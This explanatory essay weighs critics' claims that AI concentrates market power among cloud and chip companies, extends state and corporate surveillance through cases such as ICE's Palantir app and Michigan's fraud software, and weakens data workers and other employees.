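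The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has also been useful to a large technology company. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was building large AI models and had an interest in limiting their regulation.

Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, observed in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that left-leaning critics were reflexively dismissing Coxon as one more product of the industry. He shares much of their distrust, but thought this response suited their existing assumptions too well.

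Some powerful people gain if the public believes AI might kill everyone, and others gain if the public believes it won't. One of these beliefs must be true, so a claim can be useful to powerful people and still be true. Likewise, Sankar's interest in selling software to armies is no evidence that Gebru is wrong.

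## How does AI concentrate market power, on the critics' account?

The critics argue that AI improved mostly through more data and computing power, and that a few technology companies already had plenty of both, along with the customers. New AI companies therefore went to them for computers, money and a way to reach buyers, and on the critics' account have depended on them ever since. This argument doesn't require AI to be superhuman or even to work well, because a company like Amazon earns money whenever someone rents its computers to run a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot's answers are right.

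### Why scale favored large companies

Whittaker told the early part of this story in the 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture." In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their program used methods that were decades old, but they now had more than a million labeled pictures to train it on and chips fast enough to do it. Whittaker concluded that the boom that followed came less from scientific breakthroughs than from data and computing power, most of which belonged to a handful of companies.

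The Toronto team needed only two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games, so a university could still afford to compete in the contest. But the result suggested that bigger models would do better, and universities soon couldn't afford to keep up. According to the AI Now Institute, the largest technology companies moved quickly to protect their advantages and hire talent. Google bought the Toronto researchers' new company the following year.

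Costs have risen enormously since then. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, published a study titled *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It quotes Dario Amodei's April 2024 estimate that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the price would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In a document the staff obtained, one large cloud company wrote that the quality of a model's results now depended mostly on the amount of computing power used to train it.

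Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built huge cloud businesses, which rent out computers in data centers, long before chatbots became popular, so they were the obvious suppliers of the large amounts of computing that AI needs. They could also reach people in ways that a new company couldn't easily copy. Google can put its Gemini model into a search engine that most people already use, and Microsoft can add AI to the office software that companies already pay for. A start-up with an equally good model would still have to persuade those people to go somewhere else for it. Brennan and colleagues treat this control over the routes to customers as a source of power in its own right.

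### Amazon's dealings with Anthropic

An AI company may depend on the same firm for several things at once. The FTC studied three partnerships of this kind, using its legal power to demand internal documents. The amounts below had already appeared in the press or in company announcements:

| Partnership | Investment in the AI company | What the AI company agreed to spend on the investor's cloud |
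|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon invested in Anthropic in two equal rounds. Under a September 2023 contract, Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon invested in the first round. (The table does not show whether the second round came with a spending commitment.) FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending." Amazon got a stake in Anthropic, and much of the money was due to come back as sales. Amazon still had to supply the computers, but it stood to lose less than the size of its investment suggests. One of the cloud companies, which the FTC does not name, noted that it could rent the same machines to someone else if its partner ran out of money.

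Amazon invested the second $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024. It became Anthropic's "primary training partner," and Anthropic agreed to train its future models on chips that Amazon designs. Amazon doesn't sell these chips, so customers can only rent them through its cloud. The software that runs on them doesn't work with other chips, so if Anthropic wanted to leave, it would have to rewrite that software as well as move its data. OpenAI's code suggests that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to move.

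Amazon also resells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service that lets businesses rent models from several companies, and it makes models of its own. In a blog post about the study, the FTC asked what further advantages cloud companies might gain from being investor, middleman and competitor at once.

The study doesn't name the companies behind some of its most striking terms, so these may or may not apply to Amazon. One AI company could not release a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and at least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

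The partnerships may have hurt companies outside them. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency press release that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs."

The staff did not try to measure the effect on competition, so it remains only a possibility. They had documents from only five companies, up to September 2024, and made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) records that two commissioners agreed with the agency's decision only in part. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic and closed both.

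Anthropic also gained a lot from the arrangement. It had two rival cloud companies as investors, and reportedly neither held voting shares. Anthropic depended on Amazon for computing power, and Amazon could have seriously disrupted the company by withholding it, but Amazon couldn't order Anthropic to release a model or fire a researcher.

### Can free models end the dependence?

Some companies publish the "weights" of their models, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, so that anyone can download and run them. In 2024 David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* that this doesn't end outsiders' dependence on the big companies. They accept that publishing a model helps outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt it. But a person who downloads the weights doesn't get the computers needed to run the model for many users, or the data, labor and computing power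 needed to build the next one. Even the most popular software tools for building models came from Meta and Google.

A hospital that downloads a model to summarize patients' records doesn't need OpenAI's permission to use it. Nobody can withdraw the model or raise its price, and the records can stay in the building. If a few doctors use it, one good server may be enough. If thousands do, the hospital will probably rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but it can run the same weights on whichever is cheapest, which it couldn't do with a model that only one of them offered. Widder and his co-authors are right that the hospital still depends on somebody, but it is much better off when it can switch suppliers.

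In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best and reportedly needed far less computing power. This tested the critics' argument, because owning a lot of computers might matter less if good models were becoming cheap. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly 17% of its market value in a day. Brennan and colleagues point out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose that same day. They argue that cheaper models lead people to use AI more, so cloud companies rent out at least as much computing as before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

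That may well be what happened. But Brennan and colleagues also say that if computing power stays scarce, the cloud companies win by controlling the supply. If the cloud companies win whether computing power is scarce or plentiful, it is hard to see what would be evidence against their account. One answer is that AI companies might find other sources of money, computers and customers. The events of 2026 give some idea of whether they have.

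According to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, where many people go to find free models. Nvidia has a good reason to keep its promise to leave Hugging Face open, because it can profit from almost any model people download as long as they run it on Nvidia's chips. It has less reason to help people find models that run better on another company's chips. Widder and his co-authors could fairly say that this is what they meant, since the models may stay free while the main supplier of the chips owns one of the most important places for sharing them.

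### Who pays for AI research?

Whittaker's essay is mainly about universities. She argues that researchers who rely on technology companies for computing power, grants and jobs are less likely to ask questions that would embarrass those companies. She compares the companies' influence to that of the US military over American science during the Cold War. She was also skeptical of plans for the government to buy computing power for universities, because much of the money would go to the same cloud companies.

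The best-known figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies had also become much more prominent at the main academic conferences.

These figures show that companies have the resources and hire the people, but not that they change what academics study. A doctoral student might work on large language models because a company is paying for it, or because the models are interesting. Google's objection to *Stochastic Parrots* is more direct evidence, although the company's version of events differs from Gebru's and the paper came out anyway.

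*Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea to research on how people use computers, which it describes as closely tied to capital through "technological capture." It presents this as a theory to explain the field and doesn't try to measure the effect. A more convincing study would follow the same researchers over time to see whether their subjects or conclusions changed after they took a company's money. It would have to compare them with similar researchers who took none, because everyone in the field has moved toward large models.

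### The spending of 2026

Large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centers and related infrastructure in 2024, by Brennan and colleagues' count. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. The planned spending is about thirty times the total that the three partnerships in the FTC's table had invested. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July, $89 billion of it from data centers, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*.

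Spending on this scale makes it very hard for a newcomer to catch up using its own money, but it doesn't prove there is a monopoly. Four companies might spend this much because they fear one another, and they could lose a lot of it if demand is lower than expected. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, which suggests that its customers had few good alternatives, but rising demand for chips could also explain the growth on its own.

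The critics argue that AI companies have arranged for other people to share their losses. Brennan and colleagues note that electric utilities are investing billions of dollars to supply new data centers, but the centers' minimum contracts average only about two years. If a data center closes early, the utility's other customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. States also compete to attract data centers. Indiana exempts them from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, although its residents pay 7%. For one large data center with an annual electricity bill of about $493 million, the exemption would cost the state more than $1.7 billion over fifty years.

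This seems to be the critics' best evidence that size brings political as well as commercial advantages. A small business can't credibly threaten to build its next campus in Ohio. But the state may be giving away more than it needs to, as Brennan and colleagues themselves suggest. A Microsoft executive who chooses sites told the New York Times that he couldn't think of a case where tax incentives had decided the choice.

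### Competition among models

The lead in AI changes often, whereas one would expect the same company to stay in front if AI were turning into a monopoly. On September 7, 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first at 53 points on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led with 58.

Free models aren't very far behind, either. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In September 2026 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi said that a model it had released for anyone to download scored 46.3 on the same index. The gap in points is hard to convert into months, but Xiaomi clearly built a strong model without Amazon's or Microsoft's money.

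Brennan and colleagues reply that competition among models can coexist with concentration everywhere else. As models become more alike, they say, the advantage shifts to whoever owns the data centers and the products people already use. Model developers could compete fiercely on price while all renting from the same data center owner, who could find another customer if one of them failed.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks model rankings settle the question of market power. But it holds only if AI companies keep depending on the same firms, and there are several signs that this dependence has weakened since the FTC collected its documents.

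In 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's cloud was still the only one allowed to offer OpenAI's models through OpenAI's programming interface, and that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would also be available on Amazon's Bedrock. That gives OpenAI more room to bargain with Microsoft, but Amazon is another of the same three cloud companies.

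AI companies can also raise money from sources other than large technology companies. According to Brennan and colleagues, large technology companies supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI in 2023. But Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised nearly nine times what Amazon and Google had invested in the company by January 2025. OpenAI's sales have grown quickly, reaching a rate of nearly $70 billion a year by September 2026, according to unnamed sources quoted by Axios. Brennan and colleagues had called it "an unlikely prospect" that OpenAI would make money from ChatGPT's users. That judgment now looks too pessimistic, although these sales figures don't show whether OpenAI makes a profit.

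Dependence on other companies' computers is the hardest kind to escape, although at least one newcomer has partly done so. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by September 2026 its Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI. Musk was already one of the richest people alive, so his example offers little encouragement to an ordinary start-up. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that began with less, was deeply in debt when it went public in 2025 and depended almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft.

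AI companies are also gaining power over firms that depend on them. After Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models in November. Cursor can turn to other suppliers, so competition among models gives it some protection. Still, OpenAI's plan is roughly what the FTC's staff worried cloud companies might do to AI start-ups.

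The critics' claim that the old technology giants win whatever happens needs some revision. In 2012, Nvidia was not among the companies that owned the data and the customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist. All three are now powerful enough that other companies worry about depending on them. The critics' underlying claim, that only a few very rich organizations can compete at the frontier of AI, has held up better. Chips remain the tightest bottleneck, because even Nvidia relies on outside manufacturers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make them.

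The newcomers help businesses that buy AI more than they help the people subject to decisions made with it. A business is far better off with four or five strong rivals to choose from than with one supplier, because it can leave a supplier that overcharges or treats it badly. But the people subject to the decisions usually can't choose the supplier. If a benefits office wrongly cuts off someone's payments, it makes little difference to that person whether the software came from the market leader or a newcomer.

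## How does AI extend surveillance and state power, on their account?

When a benefits office wrongly cuts off someone's payments, that person can't simply switch to another government. The critics think AI worsens this imbalance of power because it lets companies and governments find out more about people and act on it more cheaply. Whittaker makes the fullest case for this, starting with advertising.

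### From advertising to AI

In May 2024 Whittaker received the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize, a German award. Her acceptance speech, quoted in *Meredith Whittaker’s speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), goes back to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration decided how American companies could use the internet. She said that advocates and the government's own agencies warned about privacy, but the administration put no limits on commercial surveillance, leaving companies free to "collect and create" as much intimate information as they liked. Advertising paid for much of the internet, and the companies that tracked people most successfully ended up with the data and computers that AI later needed. In *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), another extract, she calls AI mainly a way of marketing "the derivatives of mass surveillance" and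 of concentrated computing power.

Companies can use AI to create data about people as well as collect it. *Helmut Schmidt Future Prize Winner's Speech* (2024) describes a company that shows you an advertisement for a scooter because people whose data looks like yours bought one. You never told the company that you wanted a scooter, so its guess is a new piece of information about you, and it may be wrong. Software can guess at an illness or a religion in the same way, so a law that limits only what companies collect may do little about what they infer. A wrong guess does an advertiser little harm, but it can do a lot of damage if the police act on it.

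Whittaker's history fits Google and Meta better than it fits Microsoft or Nvidia, which grew rich by selling software and chips. It also fits language models less well, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote for others to read, not from records of what people clicked on. But Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the training data often includes personal information that developers scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. "Derivatives of mass surveillance" is therefore a fair description of a system that predicts what people will buy, but an exaggeration for a chatbot.

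### AI agents and private messages

Whittaker is wary of AI agents because of their access to messages, calendars and payments. This access is a particular problem for Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but not from other software on the phone that is allowed to read it once it arrives.

Suppose you ask an agent to arrange dinner with five friends. It reads your calendar, looks through your Signal messages to see who is free, and pays a deposit to the restaurant. If the model is too large to run on your phone, the agent sends what it reads to the AI company's computers. A court can't get the text of your conversation from Signal, which doesn't have it, but might be able to get it from the AI company. Your friends' messages are there too, although they never agreed to use an agent.

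AlgorithmWatch's *The Individual in the Machine* (2025) announced a September 2025 talk by Whittaker about protecting privacy from operating system providers as well as online platforms. The operating system largely controls what one app can see of another, so a messaging app can do little to keep an AI agent out if the phone's maker lets it in. Phone makers could reduce the problem by running smaller models on the phone or by letting each app refuse access. Both changes would make agents less useful, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

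### How much AI research is about watching people?

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They analyzed more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス* (2025). In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, though some of this presumably reflects the growth of the field.

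According to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, the researchers read the sampled documents themselves and used software to search the rest for their own list of surveillance words. The article describes an earlier version of the study, in which 68% of the sampled documents said they made it possible to extract data about human bodies or body parts. Only 1% said they dealt solely with things other than humans. The team read the papers closely because a term like "object detection" can hide the fact that a paper is about detecting people.

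A sample of 100 papers is small but adequate. If it is representative, the true share is probably between about 83% and 94%. How to define surveillance is a bigger question than sample size. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, estimated that only 5.5% of some 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were about surveillance. They counted papers that mentioned any of six tasks, such as recognizing faces or counting crowds, and left out general methods that could also help with surveillance.

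The two figures are so far apart because research can extract data about people without involving any of the six tasks. Research on helping a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, for example, counts toward the 90% but isn't one of the six tasks. Luca Soldaini, one of Kalluri's co-authors, told 404 Media that even this kind of work ends up recording people without their consent, and that police have asked for footage from self-driving cars. That's a good reason to worry about the footage, but avoiding pedestrians isn't itself surveillance. The 90% is best read as the share of research that somebody could adapt for watching people.

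### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a Palantir app called ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that the app maps possible targets, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the app to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

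AI plays a fairly modest role in ELITE. It extracts addresses from untidy documents such as arrest records and warrants, according to the government inventory described in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Much of the app's power comes from combining records, some of them commercial, that different organizations used to keep separate. ICE planned to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars more for data it can feed into a Palantir system, as Cox (2026) reported in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*.

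Other records come from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January the officials improperly shared data about millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to court filings described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). The judge paused the sharing in late May. People gave this information to get medical care, and they may delay care if they think their information could lead to an arrest.

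Safeguards on the app were weak. Officials told Loftus (2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*) that ICE put ELITE on every deportation officer's phone and let new employees use it before they had passed background checks. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, also exempted ELITE from its stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, on the grounds that the app only produces addresses and isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone. Yet those addresses help determine whose homes officers visit, even if they may not settle whether someone can be deported.

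Surveillance can also spread to people who aren't its original targets. In January an agent in Maine used a different Palantir system to create records on eight people who had been observing immigration arrests. According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), the government has acknowledged that one of these records led to a woman being stopped at the Canadian border in March. It says the agent thought the eight might threaten law enforcement. Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* reports that a department spokesperson called the observers' lawsuit "meritless" and denied that the department keeps a database that labels people domestic terrorists.

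The evidence about voters is thinner. A lawsuit described in LPM News' *Lawsuit alleges feds gathered sensitive data on Kentucky voters* (2026) alleges that a July 2026 document listed data on voters in Kentucky and five other states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE." But Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* notes that an unnamed source has said the data never went into ELITE.

Palantir gets money from this arrangement, and a position that is hard for rivals to challenge. ICE has committed about $303 million to three Palantir orders, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* (2026). Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026) reports, from a contracting document, that ICE also canceled a planned competition for its visa-vetting software and decided to move that work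 to Palantir without explaining how it had chosen the company. The more work ICE moves to Palantir, the harder it will be to leave, much as AI companies find it hard to leave a cloud provider.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that the company's software protects people from the state. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Banner and Backbone, he wrote that its permission settings can limit what each official sees and that its logs record what officials do. His argument has some merit, since an official who reads a paper file may leave no trace. But ICE decides who gets permission, and it gave access to officers whose background checks were unfinished. The logs are also useful only if someone independent reads them and can act on what they find.

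It is unclear how many arrests ELITE has led to. ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July, Cox reports, but many of those arrests took place at airports, where officers have little need for a map of home addresses.

### Commercial models and military targets

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on the wrong weapons. Officials worry that a chatbot might help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, which was still hypothetical when the paper appeared in 2024. Meanwhile, armies were already using AI to choose people and places to attack. The paper's argument goes roughly like this:

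1. Developers train commercial models on personal data.
2. Personal data is useful for finding and targeting people.
3. Nobody can reliably remove the data from a model afterwards, or stop an attacker from extracting it.
4. So commercial models may help armies, including hostile ones, to find and target people.

Their main examples of the danger are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues say these systems relied on faulty personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that none of the three is a "foundation model," the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. The examples show what can happen when an army trusts error-prone predictions about people, but not that commercial models make this more likely.

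The paper's military examples are mostly proposals and advertising. Microsoft suggested that the Pentagon could use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help its computers recognize things on a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised a system that writes targeting reports from public sources. The argument is weakest when it moves from personal data in a chatbot to a list of targets. An army that wants to find someone would surely prefer phone records or drone footage to whatever a language model has memorized. A model is probably more dangerous when used to sort through records the army already has, and removing personal data from its training wouldn't prevent that.

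The paper's security argument is stronger. Developers train commercial models on so much material from the web that they can't trace all its sources, and an enemy could plant misleading examples in it. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want armies to be able to trace the data and labor behind any AI they use, and suggest that armies may have to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

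### Michigan's fraud software

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The case shows what happens when a state acts on software that is often wrong. MiDAS was older automation rather than a modern AI model, so the case can't show what a language model would do in the same job.

One kind of error came from averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports only the total for the quarter. Software that spreads the money evenly will show her earning $500 a week while claiming to be unemployed. The agency admitted that in some cases it later found people hadn't earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed for.

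The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

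Together, these figures mean that the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

In most of the reversed fraud cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't owed but hadn't meant to cheat. The state still made a serious error by treating honest mistakes as fraud. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

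The agency reversed findings less often when an investigator had reviewed them, but it still reversed nearly half of those. The cases sent to investigators may have differed from the others to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human judgment. Having an official review the software's decisions before they affect the public seems to help, but not nearly enough if the official tends to trust the software.

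The system's mistakes didn't reduce the state's power over the people it accused. A coup might fail because the plotter's army is unreliable, but a state can keep collecting penalties for almost two years with an unreliable fraud detector. The accused had to prove that the computer was wrong, and few managed to. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency reviewed the rest only after pressure from a member of Congress, state legislators and others.

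### What does AI add to older forms of surveillance?

Critics have a stronger case when they say that AI makes mass surveillance cheaper than when they say that AI makes it possible, because states were doing it long before they had AI. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of around 16 million. It could open letters and keep files on anyone it chose.

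Suppose a government wants to read a million messages a day. If each message takes 30 seconds to read, it would need about 1,040 officials working eight-hour days. A language model could do the same work for $1,000 a day if processing each message costs a tenth of a cent. These numbers are invented, but a government that couldn't justify hiring a thousand readers might well be able to afford the model.

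AI can also do work that used to take some skill. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a case in which someone used face recognition to find web pages showing a stranger's face, then used a language model to work out the person's name, job and other details from those pages. A private detective could have done the same, but not for everyone on a train. Acharya and colleagues note that Chinese security forces reportedly use face recognition to monitor 13 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in Xinjiang.

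Errors do more damage at a larger scale, however. If software searched ten million people for 1,000 fraudsters, caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 990 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones. If checking each person took an investigator a day, the state would need more than 400 investigators for a year. It could hire them, ignore most of the warnings, or punish people without checking. Punishing without checking is the cheapest option, and Michigan came close to doing it.

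Whether AI reduces the number of officials a state needs depends partly on the task and on how much the state cares about being right. ICE uses a language model to summarize tips from the public, which DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* presents as a way to save staff time. But the agency added more than 12,000 employees around the time it introduced ELITE, Loftus reports, because it still needs officers to arrest the people whose addresses the software finds. For now, AI seems to be giving ICE's officers more to do rather than replacing them.

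Benefits offices, by contrast, can do much of their work by changing a number in a database. A caseworker who kept seeing honest people accused of fraud might have complained to a manager or called a newspaper. But in 40,195 of the cases Michigan reviewed, the computer had made the fraud finding without a caseworker.

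## How does AI weaken workers, on their account?

The critics think AI gives many workers more reason to fear losing their jobs. A caseworker with that fear will probably keep quiet about a decision she thinks is unfair. AI companies depend on badly paid people to label data and filter disturbing content. Employers use software to set pay and the pace of work, and to discipline workers. They can also hold wages down by threatening to replace people with AI, even if the AI does the work badly.

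### The people who label the data

The Toronto team that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 needed more than a million labeled pictures. Williams, Miceli and Gebru explain in their October 2022 essay, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, that the researchers who built the collection used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that divides a big job into tiny tasks and pays people as little as a few cents for each. A university could afford to have a thousand strangers each label a thousand pictures.

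Companies now use similar workers to label video for self-driving cars and to write and check material for chatbots. Content moderators remove violent posts from social media, and their decisions help train automatic filters. According to Williams and colleagues, some of these workers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Nobody has an exact count of data workers, but the Los Angeles Times' *What's behind the AI boom?* (2024) puts the number in the millions.

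Technology companies often hire data workers through outsourcing firms, which keep part of the money. WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker* describes documents CBS found about OpenAI's agreement with Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Clients paid up to $12 an hour for work that earned the worker $2. Sama presumably spent some of the difference on offices and managers, and it says it pays a fair wage for the region.

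*Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of Kenyan data workers published in June by the labor research group WageIndicator, gives more recent figures. Women reported earning about 21,850 shillings from their main employer or platform in the previous month, and men about 26,100 (around $200). At 45 hours a week, $200 a month is about $1 an hour. Adjusted for hours, most respondents' pay at least met the legal minimum for similar jobs. But by WageIndicator's estimate, only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

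The survey had only 57 respondents, all volunteers, and took place during mass layoffs. Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. The survey is therefore a poor guide to average pay, but it does show how quickly one client's decision can put a whole workforce out of a job.

For DAIR's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, 16 data workers from four continents produced their own reports, films and podcasts about their jobs. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, describes the human labor behind conversations users think they are having with a machine. These accounts reveal problems that survey designers might not think to ask about, though they can't show how common bad conditions are.

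AI companies badly need data labelers, but these workers can't demand more because a company that needs a million labels rarely needs any particular person to supply them. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* describes a Kenyan worker who made $10 to $20 an hour when he joined Remotasks, a labeling platform, but whose pay per project fell as more people signed up. AFP (2025) reports that Kenyan workers said Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company said that it had closed accounts that broke its rules and had paid for all completed work.

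Building AI doesn't technically require low pay. Anthropic told AFP that its contractors must pay data labelers at least $16 an hour. At that rate, a labeler would earn the Kenyan men's average monthly pay in less than two days. AFP doesn't say how Anthropic checks that its contractors comply.

### Software that supervises

Williams used to deliver packages for Amazon. The essay describes Mentor, an app that scored drivers on the violations it detected. Amazon also set delivery targets that many drivers found hard to meet. Some had to fasten and unfasten a seat belt up to 300 times a day, which would take half an hour at six seconds each time. So Williams and many of her colleagues buckled the belt behind their backs, which satisfied the monitoring system without slowing them down.

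The company measured whether the buckle was fastened, but safety depended on whether the belt would hold the driver in a crash. A human supervisor in the passenger seat would have noticed the difference. The company could still discipline drivers with software that missed it, because drivers had to pass the software's checks to keep their jobs.

Williams and colleagues report that there were 18.3 injuries for every 100 Amazon drivers in 2021, up nearly 40% from the year before. The 2020 rate was already almost 50% higher than at United Parcel Service (UPS). These figures don't isolate the effect of the software, since Amazon's drivers might also have had less training or more packages to deliver. Amazon said it was putting AI cameras in vans to improve safety by reducing speeding and distracted driving.

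*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber by Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, gives clearer evidence about pay. The researchers worked with drivers and union organizers to analyze 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in Britain. They compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies what each trip pays. Afterwards, drivers earned less, waited longer between jobs and found their pay harder to predict. Inequality among drivers grew, and so did Uber's share of the fares.

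The drivers weren't a random sample, and other things changed over the same period. If more people started driving for Uber, for instance, that alone could have meant longer waits and lower hourly pay, but it wouldn't so easily explain why Uber kept more of each fare. Uber could see every driver's trips, but each driver could see only his own, so drivers needed a research project to find out what had happened to their pay.

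Employers also use software to supervise data workers. Sama's moderators in Kenya, who worked for Meta, had 50 seconds to judge each video, whatever its length, and surveillance software checked that they kept to this limit. Testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* suggests that moderators could lose pay for missing such targets even when the material was hard to judge.

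### Why a bad substitute can lower pay

In their survey of the industry, Brennan and colleagues write that AI leaves many people worse off "whether or not the technology even works well." A simple model of wage bargaining shows how a company can gain a lot even by threatening to replace good workers with bad software.

Suppose a translator's work is worth $50 an hour to her employer, and she could earn $20 elsewhere. Any wage between $20 and $50 is better for both of them than no deal. If they split the difference, she gets $35. Then the employer buys translation software. It makes so many mistakes that its work is worth only $10 an hour after costs, but if the wage talks fail, he now has $10 instead of nothing. He therefore won't pay her more than $40, and splitting the difference now gives her $30, which is $5 less than before, even though he isn't using the software.

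In general, if they split the difference,

wage = (v − s + o) / 2

where v is what the worker's output is worth to the employer, s is what the software's output is worth after costs, and o is what the worker could earn elsewhere.

In practice, the wage depends on what the two sides *believe* s is. If the employer convinces the translator that the software is worth $20 an hour, she may settle for $25. Exaggerated claims about AI can therefore help employers as well as the companies selling it. The bluff works less well on people who can afford to walk out and see whether the employer really uses the software.

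AI can also make workers more valuable. If the translator uses the program for rough drafts and her work becomes worth $60 an hour, her wage rises back to $35. So the critics' argument is strongest where employers use AI mainly as an alternative to workers, and it can fail where AI mostly helps workers.

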